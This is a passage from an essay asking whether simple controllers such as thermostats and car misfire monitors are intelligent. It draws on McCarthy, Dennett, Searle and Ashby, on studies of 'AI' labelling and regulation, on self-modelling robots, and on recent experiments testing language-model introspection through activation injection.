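| Ability to cooperate | works with other devices | a little: a mechanic's scanner can read its codes |
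| Humanlike interaction | communicates as a person would | no: it has a light and a code |
| Personality | shows a believable character | no |

The fault monitor clearly succeeds only at reacting, which is a modest achievement. Rijsdijk and Hultink describe such reactions as reflexes, which need no internal model of the surroundings and do not change with experience. Their example of an adaptable product is Honeywell's Chronotherm IV thermostat, which records how long a room takes to warm up and uses the record to reach the chosen temperature on time. The thermostat therefore ranks above the fault monitor on adaptability.

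The scale also depends on what is inside the product. Rijsdijk and Hultink reserve "smart" for products with information technology, so a washing machine that runs unattended on a mechanical timer doesn't qualify. A thermostat with a chip could count as smart while one with a bending metal strip did not, even if both switched the heating at the same temperatures. None of the seven dimensions measures the main strength of a model-based diagnoser, its ability to work out a combination of faults that nobody listed. The scale suits its purpose of predicting how shoppers will react, but it is a poor guide to how well a machine solves problems.

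Consumers see both advantages and drawbacks in smart products. Rijsdijk and Hultink asked 184 consumers about products that varied on five of the dimensions, and they generally saw smarter products as riskier. They considered more autonomy an advantage but a high level of multifunctionality a drawback. In *How (differently) are smart products perceived?*, Fricke, Pieper and Woisetschläger (2020) had 1,661 people rate 36 products on all seven dimensions and found six distinct clusters. This fits McCarthy's view that machine intelligence varies in kind as well as degree.

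### What the label does to buyers

Experiments on labels mostly use the term "AI" rather than "smart" or "intelligent". For example, in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets in three rounds with the same ordinary mouse. In one round the students believed that machine learning was smoothing and speeding up the cursor. In another they rested their left hand on a sensor that supposedly used their heart rate and sweat to improve control. Both systems were fake, and the researchers staged a setup error to make the story more convincing.

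Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other setups, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The ratings averaged 3.61 for the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.64 for the two fake systems, a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations. Their performance hardly changed. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the fake systems, and the students missed 8 to 9% of targets in every condition. When interviewers asked about deception, no one suspected any, and some students described the machine-learning mouse as smoother or faster.

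Participants had to make a comparison, which probably widened the gap in their expectations. With 28 people, the study could also have missed a small effect on performance. Still, the label changed what people expected from a device most of them had used for years.

An earlier experiment, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), changed only the name of a decision-making system. According to von Felten and colleagues' summary, people thought the system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called something like "computer", but for some uses they also thought it was less fair and trusted it less.

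The label can raise expectations of what a product will do and still put buyers off, perhaps because it lowers their trust. Mesut Cicek and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 US adults to compare product descriptions with and without the term "artificial intelligence", according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that people were less willing to buy "in every single case" when a description mentioned AI than when it used "high tech". The effect was stronger for riskier products.

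Buyers may also forgive a company for falsely claiming to use AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, showed each of 401 Americans one of four stories about an invented health insurer that covered less than the customer had hoped. The insurer said either that it used AI or that it didn't, and the next screen revealed whether this was true. Compared with a true claim to use AI, a false one had no significant effect on attitudes or willingness to renew. But people judged the company more harshly when it falsely denied using AI than when its denial was true. They might react differently to a washing machine, since an insurer's secret use of AI suggests that a computer is rejecting claims.

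These results do little to explain why companies are so keen on the label if they use it only to attract buyers. Attracting investors may be a stronger motive. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite estimates that startups mentioning AI attract 15 to 50% more investment than those that do not.

### When regulators object

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, has told companies to ask questions about their AI claims. According to Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, these include whether the company is exaggerating what its product can do, whether it is promising that the product does something better than one without AI, and whether the product uses AI at all.

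DoNotPay advertised its online service for drafting legal documents as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

The investment adviser Delphia told investors that its machine learning used client data to help choose investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, found that Delphia had not built the system it described, and announced in March 2024 that the firm would pay a $225,000 penalty.

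Neither agency needed to define intelligence, because both companies had made claims specific enough to check. The label "intelligent washing machine" is much harder to challenge because, in the engineering sense, it means only that the machine has a sensor and a program, and the Matsushita design has both.

### How machines lose the label

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine can solve a problem, people no longer treat solving it as evidence of intelligence. She called the result an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and its researchers are left with the problems they have not yet solved. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained similarly that when researchers work out how to do a piece of AI, people dismiss that piece as just computation.

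McCorduck's complaint is about machines' success, while Brooks's is about people's understanding of them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which the mathematician Alan Turing had already described the effect of understanding. If we can explain and predict what a machine does, Turing wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had discovered its rules, did not.

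For decades many people regarded chess as a test of intellect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force, searching through enormous numbers of positions. Speech recognition was once a central problem of AI, but as it became reliable and common, people came to see it as ordinary engineering.

People sometimes drop the label for more mundane reasons. During the "AI winters", when funding and confidence collapsed, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. Techniques can also lose the label as they become familiar, and European guidance on AI law even treats long use as a sign that a technique is not AI.

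### Moving the goalposts, or learning about the task

One explanation of the AI effect is that people change the criteria for intelligence to protect the idea that humans are special. The psychologists Santoro and Monin found some support for this. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in their main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. In another of their studies, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the same effect.

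This shows that news about AI can change people's idea of what makes us human, but not that people change their standard for intelligence. Someone could decide that morality is more central to humanity and still think a chess program is intelligent.

On the other reading, people learn something about the task. They had assumed that only a broadly capable mind could play chess well, because every strong player they knew had one. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well by search even if it could do almost nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence were correcting a mistake about chess, without necessarily changing what they meant by "intelligence".

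One way to tell the readings apart is to look at what people said beforehand. Critics who accept a test and reject it only after a machine passes have probably changed their standard to exclude the machine. But some critics of machine chess objected nearly half a century before Deep Blue's victory. Gonçalves recounts that in 1949, when Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him to consider human language instead, and that his critics dismissed chess as bound by rules.

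A second test is whether people apply the new standard to humans. An experimenter could describe a solver that works through a puzzle by mechanically checking every possibility, and tell half the participants that the solver is a person and the other half that it is a machine. If the description lowers ratings of intelligence equally for both, people are judging the method, but if it lowers them only for the machine, they are protecting the idea that humans are unique.

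An experiment could also separate success from explanation by telling some participants only that a machine had succeeded, while also telling others how. If success alone lowers their opinion of the task, that favours the goalposts reading, whereas the learning reading predicts that the explanation is what lowers it. There is little evidence so far on the effect of explanations. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), an experiment with an AI assistant, about 75% of the people shown a brief rationale for its output noticed it, but it had almost no effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was. This is a weak test of Turing's idea, because reading a short rationale is very different from discovering a machine's rules. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that even a real understanding of the mechanism often doesn't remove the impression of a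 mind, since people respond socially to computers they know are machines.

The learning reading is harder to defend for language than for chess. Turing's critics chose language as a test in advance, and AI models can now converse well. Gonçalves asks who, before this happened, would have claimed that learning and using language required no intelligence. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, while a general-purpose model of 2026 can also write software and prove theorems. Someone could still argue that language, like chess, has turned out to need less than people thought, because a model can learn it from patterns in text. But given what else these models can do, rejecting language as a test requires a better reason than the one that worked for chess.

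The AI effect explains little about the fault monitor. A mechanic needs years of practice to diagnose a misfire by ear, but the monitor compares a time interval with a limit, which few people probably ever thought took intelligence. The effect is more likely to apply to model-based diagnosis, since its founding papers appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and its reasoning can look routine once someone has seen it worked through. But anyone who calls it routine for that reason should also call an engineer's reasoning routine when it follows the same steps to find the fault.

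## Whether a simple controller has beliefs and goals

Many people would expect an intelligent thing to have beliefs and goals. Appliances seem to have neither, yet people often talk as if they did. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, according to which a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He thought the manufacturer was probably right that the word would help some users. He had already argued that such statements can be correct, even about a thermostat.

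### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is legitimate to say a machine believes, knows or wants something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The statement is useful if it helps someone to understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He adds that talk of beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

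McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when its complete code is available. Anyone with the code could in principle work out the program's behaviour by simulating it, but its state at a given moment is usually hidden, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Engineers can also find a fault by asking which false belief would explain it, then reading only enough of the code to see how that belief arose. For example, if a time-sharing system, which divides a computer among many users, won't run someone's program, a programmer might guess that it believes the person's quota is exhausted, or that the person doesn't want to run anything. The programmer can often test such guesses while knowing little about how the system works internally.

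McCarthy's thermostat changes the heat only when the room is a degree above or below the chosen temperature. He ascribes three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK.

To prevent people from ascribing whatever they like, McCarthy proposes criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs at once. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. A good choice of B should, among other things, meet these conditions:

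- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change in reasonable ways, for example through observation or inference.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- They explain the machine's behaviour, in that it does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- There are no more of them than the explanation needs.

Under the last condition, a stone has no beliefs because it does nothing that needs explaining. The thermostat meets the conditions fairly well. Its three beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that suit its goal, although it does not reason.

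McCarthy concedes that people can understand a thermostat well without mentioning beliefs, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He calls the benefit of ascribing beliefs to it "modest", though the same three beliefs describe thermostats with different mechanisms. He also grants that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on and need not understand the concept "too cold". The structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is in our language, not in the thermostat.

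McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. This condition seems harder to meet than he suggests. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, she may put on a sweater, shut a window or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. If a thermostat "believes" the same thing, we can predict only that it will signal the furnace, so the ascription expresses a small part of what it would express about Ann. This would probably not persuade McCarthy, who ascribes mental qualities one at a time and declines to answer objections that a machine must also do something else before it can have any.

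### What cars have gained since 1979

In a note, McCarthy says that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars. He suspects the same is true of a computer's basic hardware considered apart from its program. This was a good comparison in 1979, when few cars had programs.

On-board diagnostics has given cars states that a belief could correspond to. One is P0301, the misfire code for cylinder 1. Like the thermostat's beliefs, it comes from observation and leads to action. The computer also reports it, and McCarthy wants a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs unless it is lying. Ascribing the belief is useful too. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong with cylinder 1 can ask why the computer "thinks" it is misfiring, and look for a cause such as a damaged sensor wheel. McCarthy's remark about cars is therefore out of date, at least for the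 engine computer.

The fault monitor's goal is harder to identify. A thermostat's goal is a certain temperature, and it acts to reach it, while a fault monitor only reports. We could say the monitor wants the driver to know about serious misfires. But if the driver ignores the warning light for a year, the monitor just keeps it on, whereas a person with that goal would try something else.

### What Dennett would add to a thermostat

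In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

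Dennett argues that being a believer is nothing more than having behaviour that this last strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. This definition seems too broad. He imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The strategy correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett excludes it because anyone applying the strategy already knows that it will stay put and chooses its beliefs and desires to fit.

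A good engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat's behavior. Dennett denies that this makes the thermostat a believer for its owner but not for the engineer. He says people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still be missing something if they did not see that countless other movements, by the same broker or a different one, would have placed the same order.

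In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" does, so talk of beliefs adds something. A simple thermostat doesn't meet this standard, because one mechanism explains every time it turns on the heat.

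Dennett begins by replacing the words in the thermostat's supposed beliefs with letters, because it lacks the concepts of heat and boilers. In his version, it can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. Nothing in the device makes its states about temperature, since someone could connect it to a water tank or a train and it would regulate the water level or the speed instead.

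He then supposes that the thermostat can also see people shivering, hear complaints about the cold, and conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each state now has more possible causes and effects, and can serve as a premise for further reasoning. With every addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes. Eventually we can't imagine any other setting in which it would work, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

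Dennett finds "no magic moment" in this process at which real belief begins. The differences are of degree, but they are so large that we learn very little about how a person works from understanding a thermostat.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that this approach erases the distinction it was supposed to explain. The paper is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Because the man understands neither the questions nor his answers, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

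Searle objects separately to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. He argues that a science of the mind has to distinguish things with minds from things without them, and that the difference must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise people could count hurricanes as mental if they liked. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. If "that hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and the theory cannot explain how they differ from thermostats and livers. He says we find it natural to describe a door as knowing when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but we are speaking metaphorically.

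In a reply published the same year, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denies that he ever credited all machinery with beliefs. He says that telephones, light switches and calculators have none, and that a system qualifies only if someone's knowledge about it is best expressed in terms of beliefs. Thermostats sometimes meet this condition. For example, a parent might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, because a number system without 1 would be strange even though nobody needs a number system to deal with a single object.

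McCarthy is right that his view does not imply that everything has a mind. He had written that *most machines capable of problem solving* seem to have beliefs, which Searle restated as a claim about most of the machines in the room, and his note about cars shows that he was willing to deny that some machines have beliefs. But his reply makes belief depend on what "someone" knows, and an engineer and a child know different things about the same thermostat. Searle objects to exactly this dependence on the observer. Dennett's version holds up better because it relies on a property of the systems themselves, how closely their states are tied to one particular environment. It still does not provide the difference in kind that Searle wanted, because systems vary in this property only by degree.

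Searle's position also has a weakness. He admits that he is asserting without argument that thermostats lack beliefs, so he gives doubters no reason to agree. His Chinese room argument applies to every program, so it leads to the same conclusion about a fault monitor as about a general-purpose AI model of 2026. That conclusion may be correct about literal understanding, but it doesn't help us compare the two.

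### Testing the views on a fault code

The state that P0301 records has three features of a belief. It can be false, as when a rough road jolts the crankshaft of a healthy engine and the software registers a misfire. It can be corrected, since the software erases a pending code after a clean trip under similar conditions. It also leads to action, because the software switches on the warning light. The state comes in two strengths, pending and confirmed, and Searle had said that real beliefs can be strong or weak. But he also said that they can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, which a fault code cannot be.

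The false alarm on the rough road also fits Dennett's account of error. He holds that a false belief normally arises from many true ones. Here the interval was too long and cylinder 1 was due to fire, and only the conclusion was wrong.

The code was false if P0301 means "cylinder 1 is misfiring", but true if it means "the interval for cylinder 1 exceeded the limit". A monitor that only compares intervals with a limit would behave the same way under either reading. The word "misfiring" comes from the engineers who designed the test and the mechanics who read the code, just as "too cold" comes from the people who describe the thermostat. Searle could fairly say this was his point, that whatever meaning the code has is in the minds of the people who use it.

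Dennett's additions begin to answer this objection. If the car can detect a rough road and suspend the monitor, a long interval no longer always counts towards a code, so the code corresponds more closely to misfires than to long intervals. The misfire monitor in GM's small 1996 car also needed seven other sensors to work. Someone trying to fool it on a workbench would have to imitate the coolant temperature and vehicle speed as well as the crankshaft signal. The monitor therefore fits fewer environments than a thermostat does, but still far more than a person does.

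The four test systems differ in how much can affect a belief and how much the belief can affect:

| System | A belief we might ascribe | What can change it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the room is too cold | a temperature reading | turning on the heat |
| Fault monitor | cylinder 1 is misfiring | crankshaft timing over one or more trips | a stored code and a light |
| Model-based diagnoser | multiplier M1 is broken | any measurement that its description links to M1 | conclusions about other parts, and a choice of what to measure next |
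| General-purpose AI model | this program crashes because a file is missing | an error message, a test or a user's remark | a repair, an explanation or a question, depending on the task |

Bennett's standard separates the fault monitor from the model-based diagnoser. A fixed comparison explains each of the monitor's codes, so saying it has beliefs is mainly a convenient shorthand. The diagnoser can reach the conclusion "M1 is broken" from many combinations of readings and use it in many inferences. Nobody could easily describe what those cases have in common without mentioning what the program takes to be true of M1. On McCarthy's or Dennett's view, it seems reasonable to say that the diagnoser has beliefs about its parts, and that the fault monitor has them only in a very limited sense.

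### Why belief is not enough for intelligence

Granting that the thermostat has three beliefs does not show that it is intelligent. A belief is a certain kind of state, and intelligence has more to do with how well a system uses such states. A beginner at chess, for example, can know where every piece is but use that knowledge poorly and lose in ten moves.

McCarthy thought the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and he blamed this for many of their weaknesses. He thought general intelligence would require much more, including general models of how situations change, of other agents with goals and strategies, and of how to obtain information, none of which a thermostat has.

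W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), proposed a much less demanding test of intelligence that doesn't mention beliefs. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) declines to inquire into the "real" nature of intelligence and treats it as the power of appropriate selection. Producing answers is easy, he argues, because any random process will eventually produce all of them. A child's doodles could include a correct equation of 13 symbols. With 50 options for each symbol, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, and by Ashby's calculation the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the right one, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second. A child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the wrong strings.

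Selection has the advantage of being measurable. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits. In Ashby's example, a man who hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows makes a 1-bit selection, and his secretary, who finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a 15.6-bit one.

By this measure, a thermostat switching between on and off selects at most 1 bit at a time. The misfire monitor in GM's three-cylinder car has four codes, so if it stores one code or none, it selects at most log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. A model-based diagnoser that identifies one combination of working and broken parts selects 5 bits in the five-part circuit and 50 bits in a device with 50 parts. A general-purpose AI model that writes a correct 13-symbol equation selects up to 73 bits, or somewhat fewer if other equations would have worked equally well.

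Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, it tried new internal settings from a table of random numbers until they did. It had about 300,000 possible combinations, so if only one had worked, finding it would have required about 18 bits of selection. Like a thermostat, the Homeostat acted to keep a variable within limits, but it had far more options to choose from.

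Ashby also wrote in *What is an intelligent machine?* that neither people nor machines can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. No diagnostic program, however clever, could therefore trace a fuel-vapour leak to a loose cap from the pressure curve alone. It would need a second reading, such as the fuel level.

The bit count puts the four systems in roughly the order most people would expect, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. Looking up a plumber in the directory scores higher than diagnosing the five-part circuit, although it takes no reasoning beyond knowing the alphabet. By this measure, even a garden sieve, one of Ashby's examples of selection, has some intelligence because it picks stones out of soil. Ashby can reply that intelligence is a matter of degree and that a sieve has very little of it, but he would still have to rank the directory search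 above the diagnosis unless he considered how each reaches its answer.

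## Whether monitoring oneself is a mark of intelligence

Much of the appeal of self-diagnosis comes from the word "self". A thermostat monitors a room, but a car that reports a misfire monitors its own condition, which sounds more sophisticated. McCarthy wanted something similar for his house. In his 1979 paper he recalls that the upstairs rooms had recently become too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

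The plumber had to come twice. In the meantime, the household turned the whole system off until the house cooled, then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the system was physically capable of doing this itself but had neither the knowledge nor the will. Since plumbers were becoming more expensive and microcomputers cheaper, he imagined a controller that would know much more about the house and "its own state of health". It would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

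Cars now do much of what McCarthy imagined his controller doing. Their on-board diagnostics (OBD II) check many parts and report the ones that fail, and many engine computers switch to a default value when a sensor stops working. If the imagined controller would have been more intelligent than the one McCarthy had, these cars have a claim to intelligence too.

### Body, software and knowledge

McCarthy defines introspection in a machine as forming beliefs about its own mental state. In a simple form, a program checks whether it has a piece of information and requests it if not. He also mentions operating systems that compute a checksum of themselves every few minutes to verify that no malfunction has changed them.

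A checksum is a number that a program calculates from everything in a stretch of memory. If the memory holds 12, 7 and 30, a very simple checksum is their total, 49. If a fault later turns the 7 into 15, the total becomes 57, and the mismatch reveals the damage. If another fault also turned the 30 into 22, the total would be 49 again, so real systems use formulas that miss fewer errors. Cars use checksums too, and their standard fault codes include P0601, for a failed checksum in the control computer's own memory.

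McCarthy's examples involve three different things that a machine can monitor. The stuck valve is part of the heating system's body, the checksum concerns software, and the program that asks for missing information is keeping track of its own knowledge. The four test systems do very differently on the three:

| System | Its body | Its software | Its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no |
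| Car's fault monitors | yes, for the faults engineers listed | a little, through checksums | barely: readiness indicators record which checks are unfinished |
| Model-based diagnoser | yes, as far as its description goes | only if the description includes it | yes, in one respect: it tracks which diagnoses remain possible and what to measure next |
| General-purpose AI model | not usually | it can test code, but reports its own internal states unreliably | partly: it can often say that it is unsure, but may be wrong about that |

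Monitoring one's own hardware requires little that is specific to the self. If a technician connected a car's misfire monitor to the crankshaft sensor of an identical engine on the next bench, the monitor would work as before, but it would be diagnosing another machine. A model-based diagnoser could likewise apply its description of the hardware to any copy of it. In both cases, the process counts as self-diagnosis only because of which machine the sensors are connected to. So if diagnosing the neighbouring engine takes no intelligence, the monitor doesn't need any to diagnose its own.

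To find out what it doesn't know, a program has to consult its own memory. McCarthy thought that useful machines rarely had beliefs about their own beliefs. His thermostat, for example, may believe that the room is too hot, but it does not believe that it believes this. He thought that programs would need such beliefs to reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it.

### Four levels of self-awareness

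McCarthy did not expect self-awareness to be a single property, and he describes four levels of it:

- The machine can almost always observe or control certain quantities, as people can usually feel and move their joints.
- It has a term for itself, "I", and treats itself as a lasting object with a location and other ordinary properties.
- It regards itself as one actor among others, able to do things under similar conditions.
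- It can apply "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself, has beliefs about past situations, and can imagine future ones.

A fault monitor belongs on the lowest level. The engine computer constantly observes the crankshaft's speed and controls the fuel, and McCarthy was inclined to count this as the most primitive self-consciousness, though he had no strong arguments against anyone who wanted to require more. The monitor has no "I", because the fault code P0301 refers to cylinder 1 and nothing in the software relates that cylinder to a car that lasts over time and could be in a garage or on a motorway. Many cars store their own identification number, but as a label to send to a scanner. The monitor does have one part of the highest level, because a freeze frame records a past situation.

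A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify. It uses "I" fluently and can discuss what it believes, wants and might do tomorrow. If using these words is enough, it easily reaches the top level. But it learned to use them from text in which people describe themselves, so its fluency does not show that the words correspond to anything inside it.

### Robots that work out their own shape

Engineers program a fault monitor with a list of the car's parts and their expected readings. A robot can work out some of this for itself. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints, joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors. The robot began with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together.

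The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of its structure that would explain the readings. It then looked for a movement for which the models made different predictions, tried it, and discarded or revised the models that did badly. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to work out a gait in simulation before trying it for real. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

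The robot chooses its movements on the same principle that the General Diagnostic Engine uses to choose measurements, which is to pick the observation that best separates the remaining explanations. But the General Diagnostic Engine received a complete description of the correct device, and losing a leg changes the design. The robot could represent that change because it was estimating its own design rather than being given it. Its designers still supplied the parts list, the physics simulator and the goal of moving forward.

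Later robots needed less help. In 2022 a group that included Lipson surrounded a robot arm with five cameras and let it move freely for about three hours. A neural network learned which points in space the arm would occupy for any setting of its motors, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson described a robot that needed only brief video from an ordinary camera to learn a model of its body. The robot could use the model to plan movements, detect that its body no longer matched the model, and recover from damage.

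Unlike a warning light, these robots use a model of themselves to choose new behaviour, and that use is the main reason to call them intelligent. A robot arm that learned an equally good model of another arm, and planned for it equally well, would be just as impressive.

### Asking a language model about its own state

McCarthy observed that a program has one advantage over people because its entire memory is available for inspection. It could even predict its own reaction to an input, although no faster than it reacts, or make the prediction and then do the opposite. He added that programs of the time did little interesting introspection because programmers did not know how to make a program examine itself usefully.

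Nobody programmed language models to monitor themselves, but they may have learned to. Conversation alone cannot show whether they have. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model might correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual type of language model, because its training taught it to, without examining itself. In the study, which Anthropic first released in late 2025, Lindsey instead changed something inside a model and tested whether the model noticed.

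While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

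Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model and not pass through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition, which is also the only one that clearly excludes a car. A car's fault code P0601, which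 is far more dependable than Opus 4.1's introspective reports, meets the first three conditions because it is accurate, depends on the memory it describes, and doesn't require the computer to read its own earlier messages.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* why the last condition is so hard to test. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations passes a threshold could detect injections reliably. This rule, which is effectively a fault monitor, would behave like a genuine self-monitor but, in their view, would not monitor the state as such.

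They also found that models confuse different kinds of disturbance. In one condition, the researchers left the activations unchanged, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had distinguished injections from normal trials reasonably well, often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. The models seem to detect that something is unusual, much as a simple misfire monitor registers a long interval without distinguishing a misfire from a pothole.

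The mechanism seems to involve more than a single threshold. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two stages. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". Before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported detecting something about 40% of the time, whether or not there was an injection. Afterwards it had almost no false alarms. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3%. Apparently, some of its failures to report injections came from a trained reluctance to claim inner states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found signs of detection inside Qwen 32B, which usually answers "no".

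A wider survey, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), tested eight models with public weights, taking over 78,000 measurements. When asked whether something had altered their computation, the models scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, their activations contained evidence of the changes, which a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations directly) detected 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

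Success at self-monitoring can also be less impressive than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which. The model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a linear probe scored 99.1%, and a probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, and a model that detects it may have no wider access to its own workings. When the researchers introduced the disturbance a few layers later, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

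A model's access to its own internal states may be patchy. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report the rest. In December, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, but only their makers can examine in this way the models that most plausibly have the ability. Poor results from smaller open models therefore don't settle what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

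### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Self-monitoring is not enough for intelligence in any demanding sense. A car reports a misfire more dependably than Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought, but the car can't do anything else that Opus can. If monitoring itself made the car intelligent, a smoke alarm that chirps when its battery runs low would be intelligent too.

Whether intelligence requires self-monitoring depends on what the machine monitors. People born without the ability to feel pain often fail to notice injuries, and some people who have had a stroke are unaware that an arm is paralysed. People with either condition can still reason well about other things. An AI model with no information about the temperature of its processors is in a similar position. Intelligence does not require monitoring one's body, though doing so helps keep it in working order.

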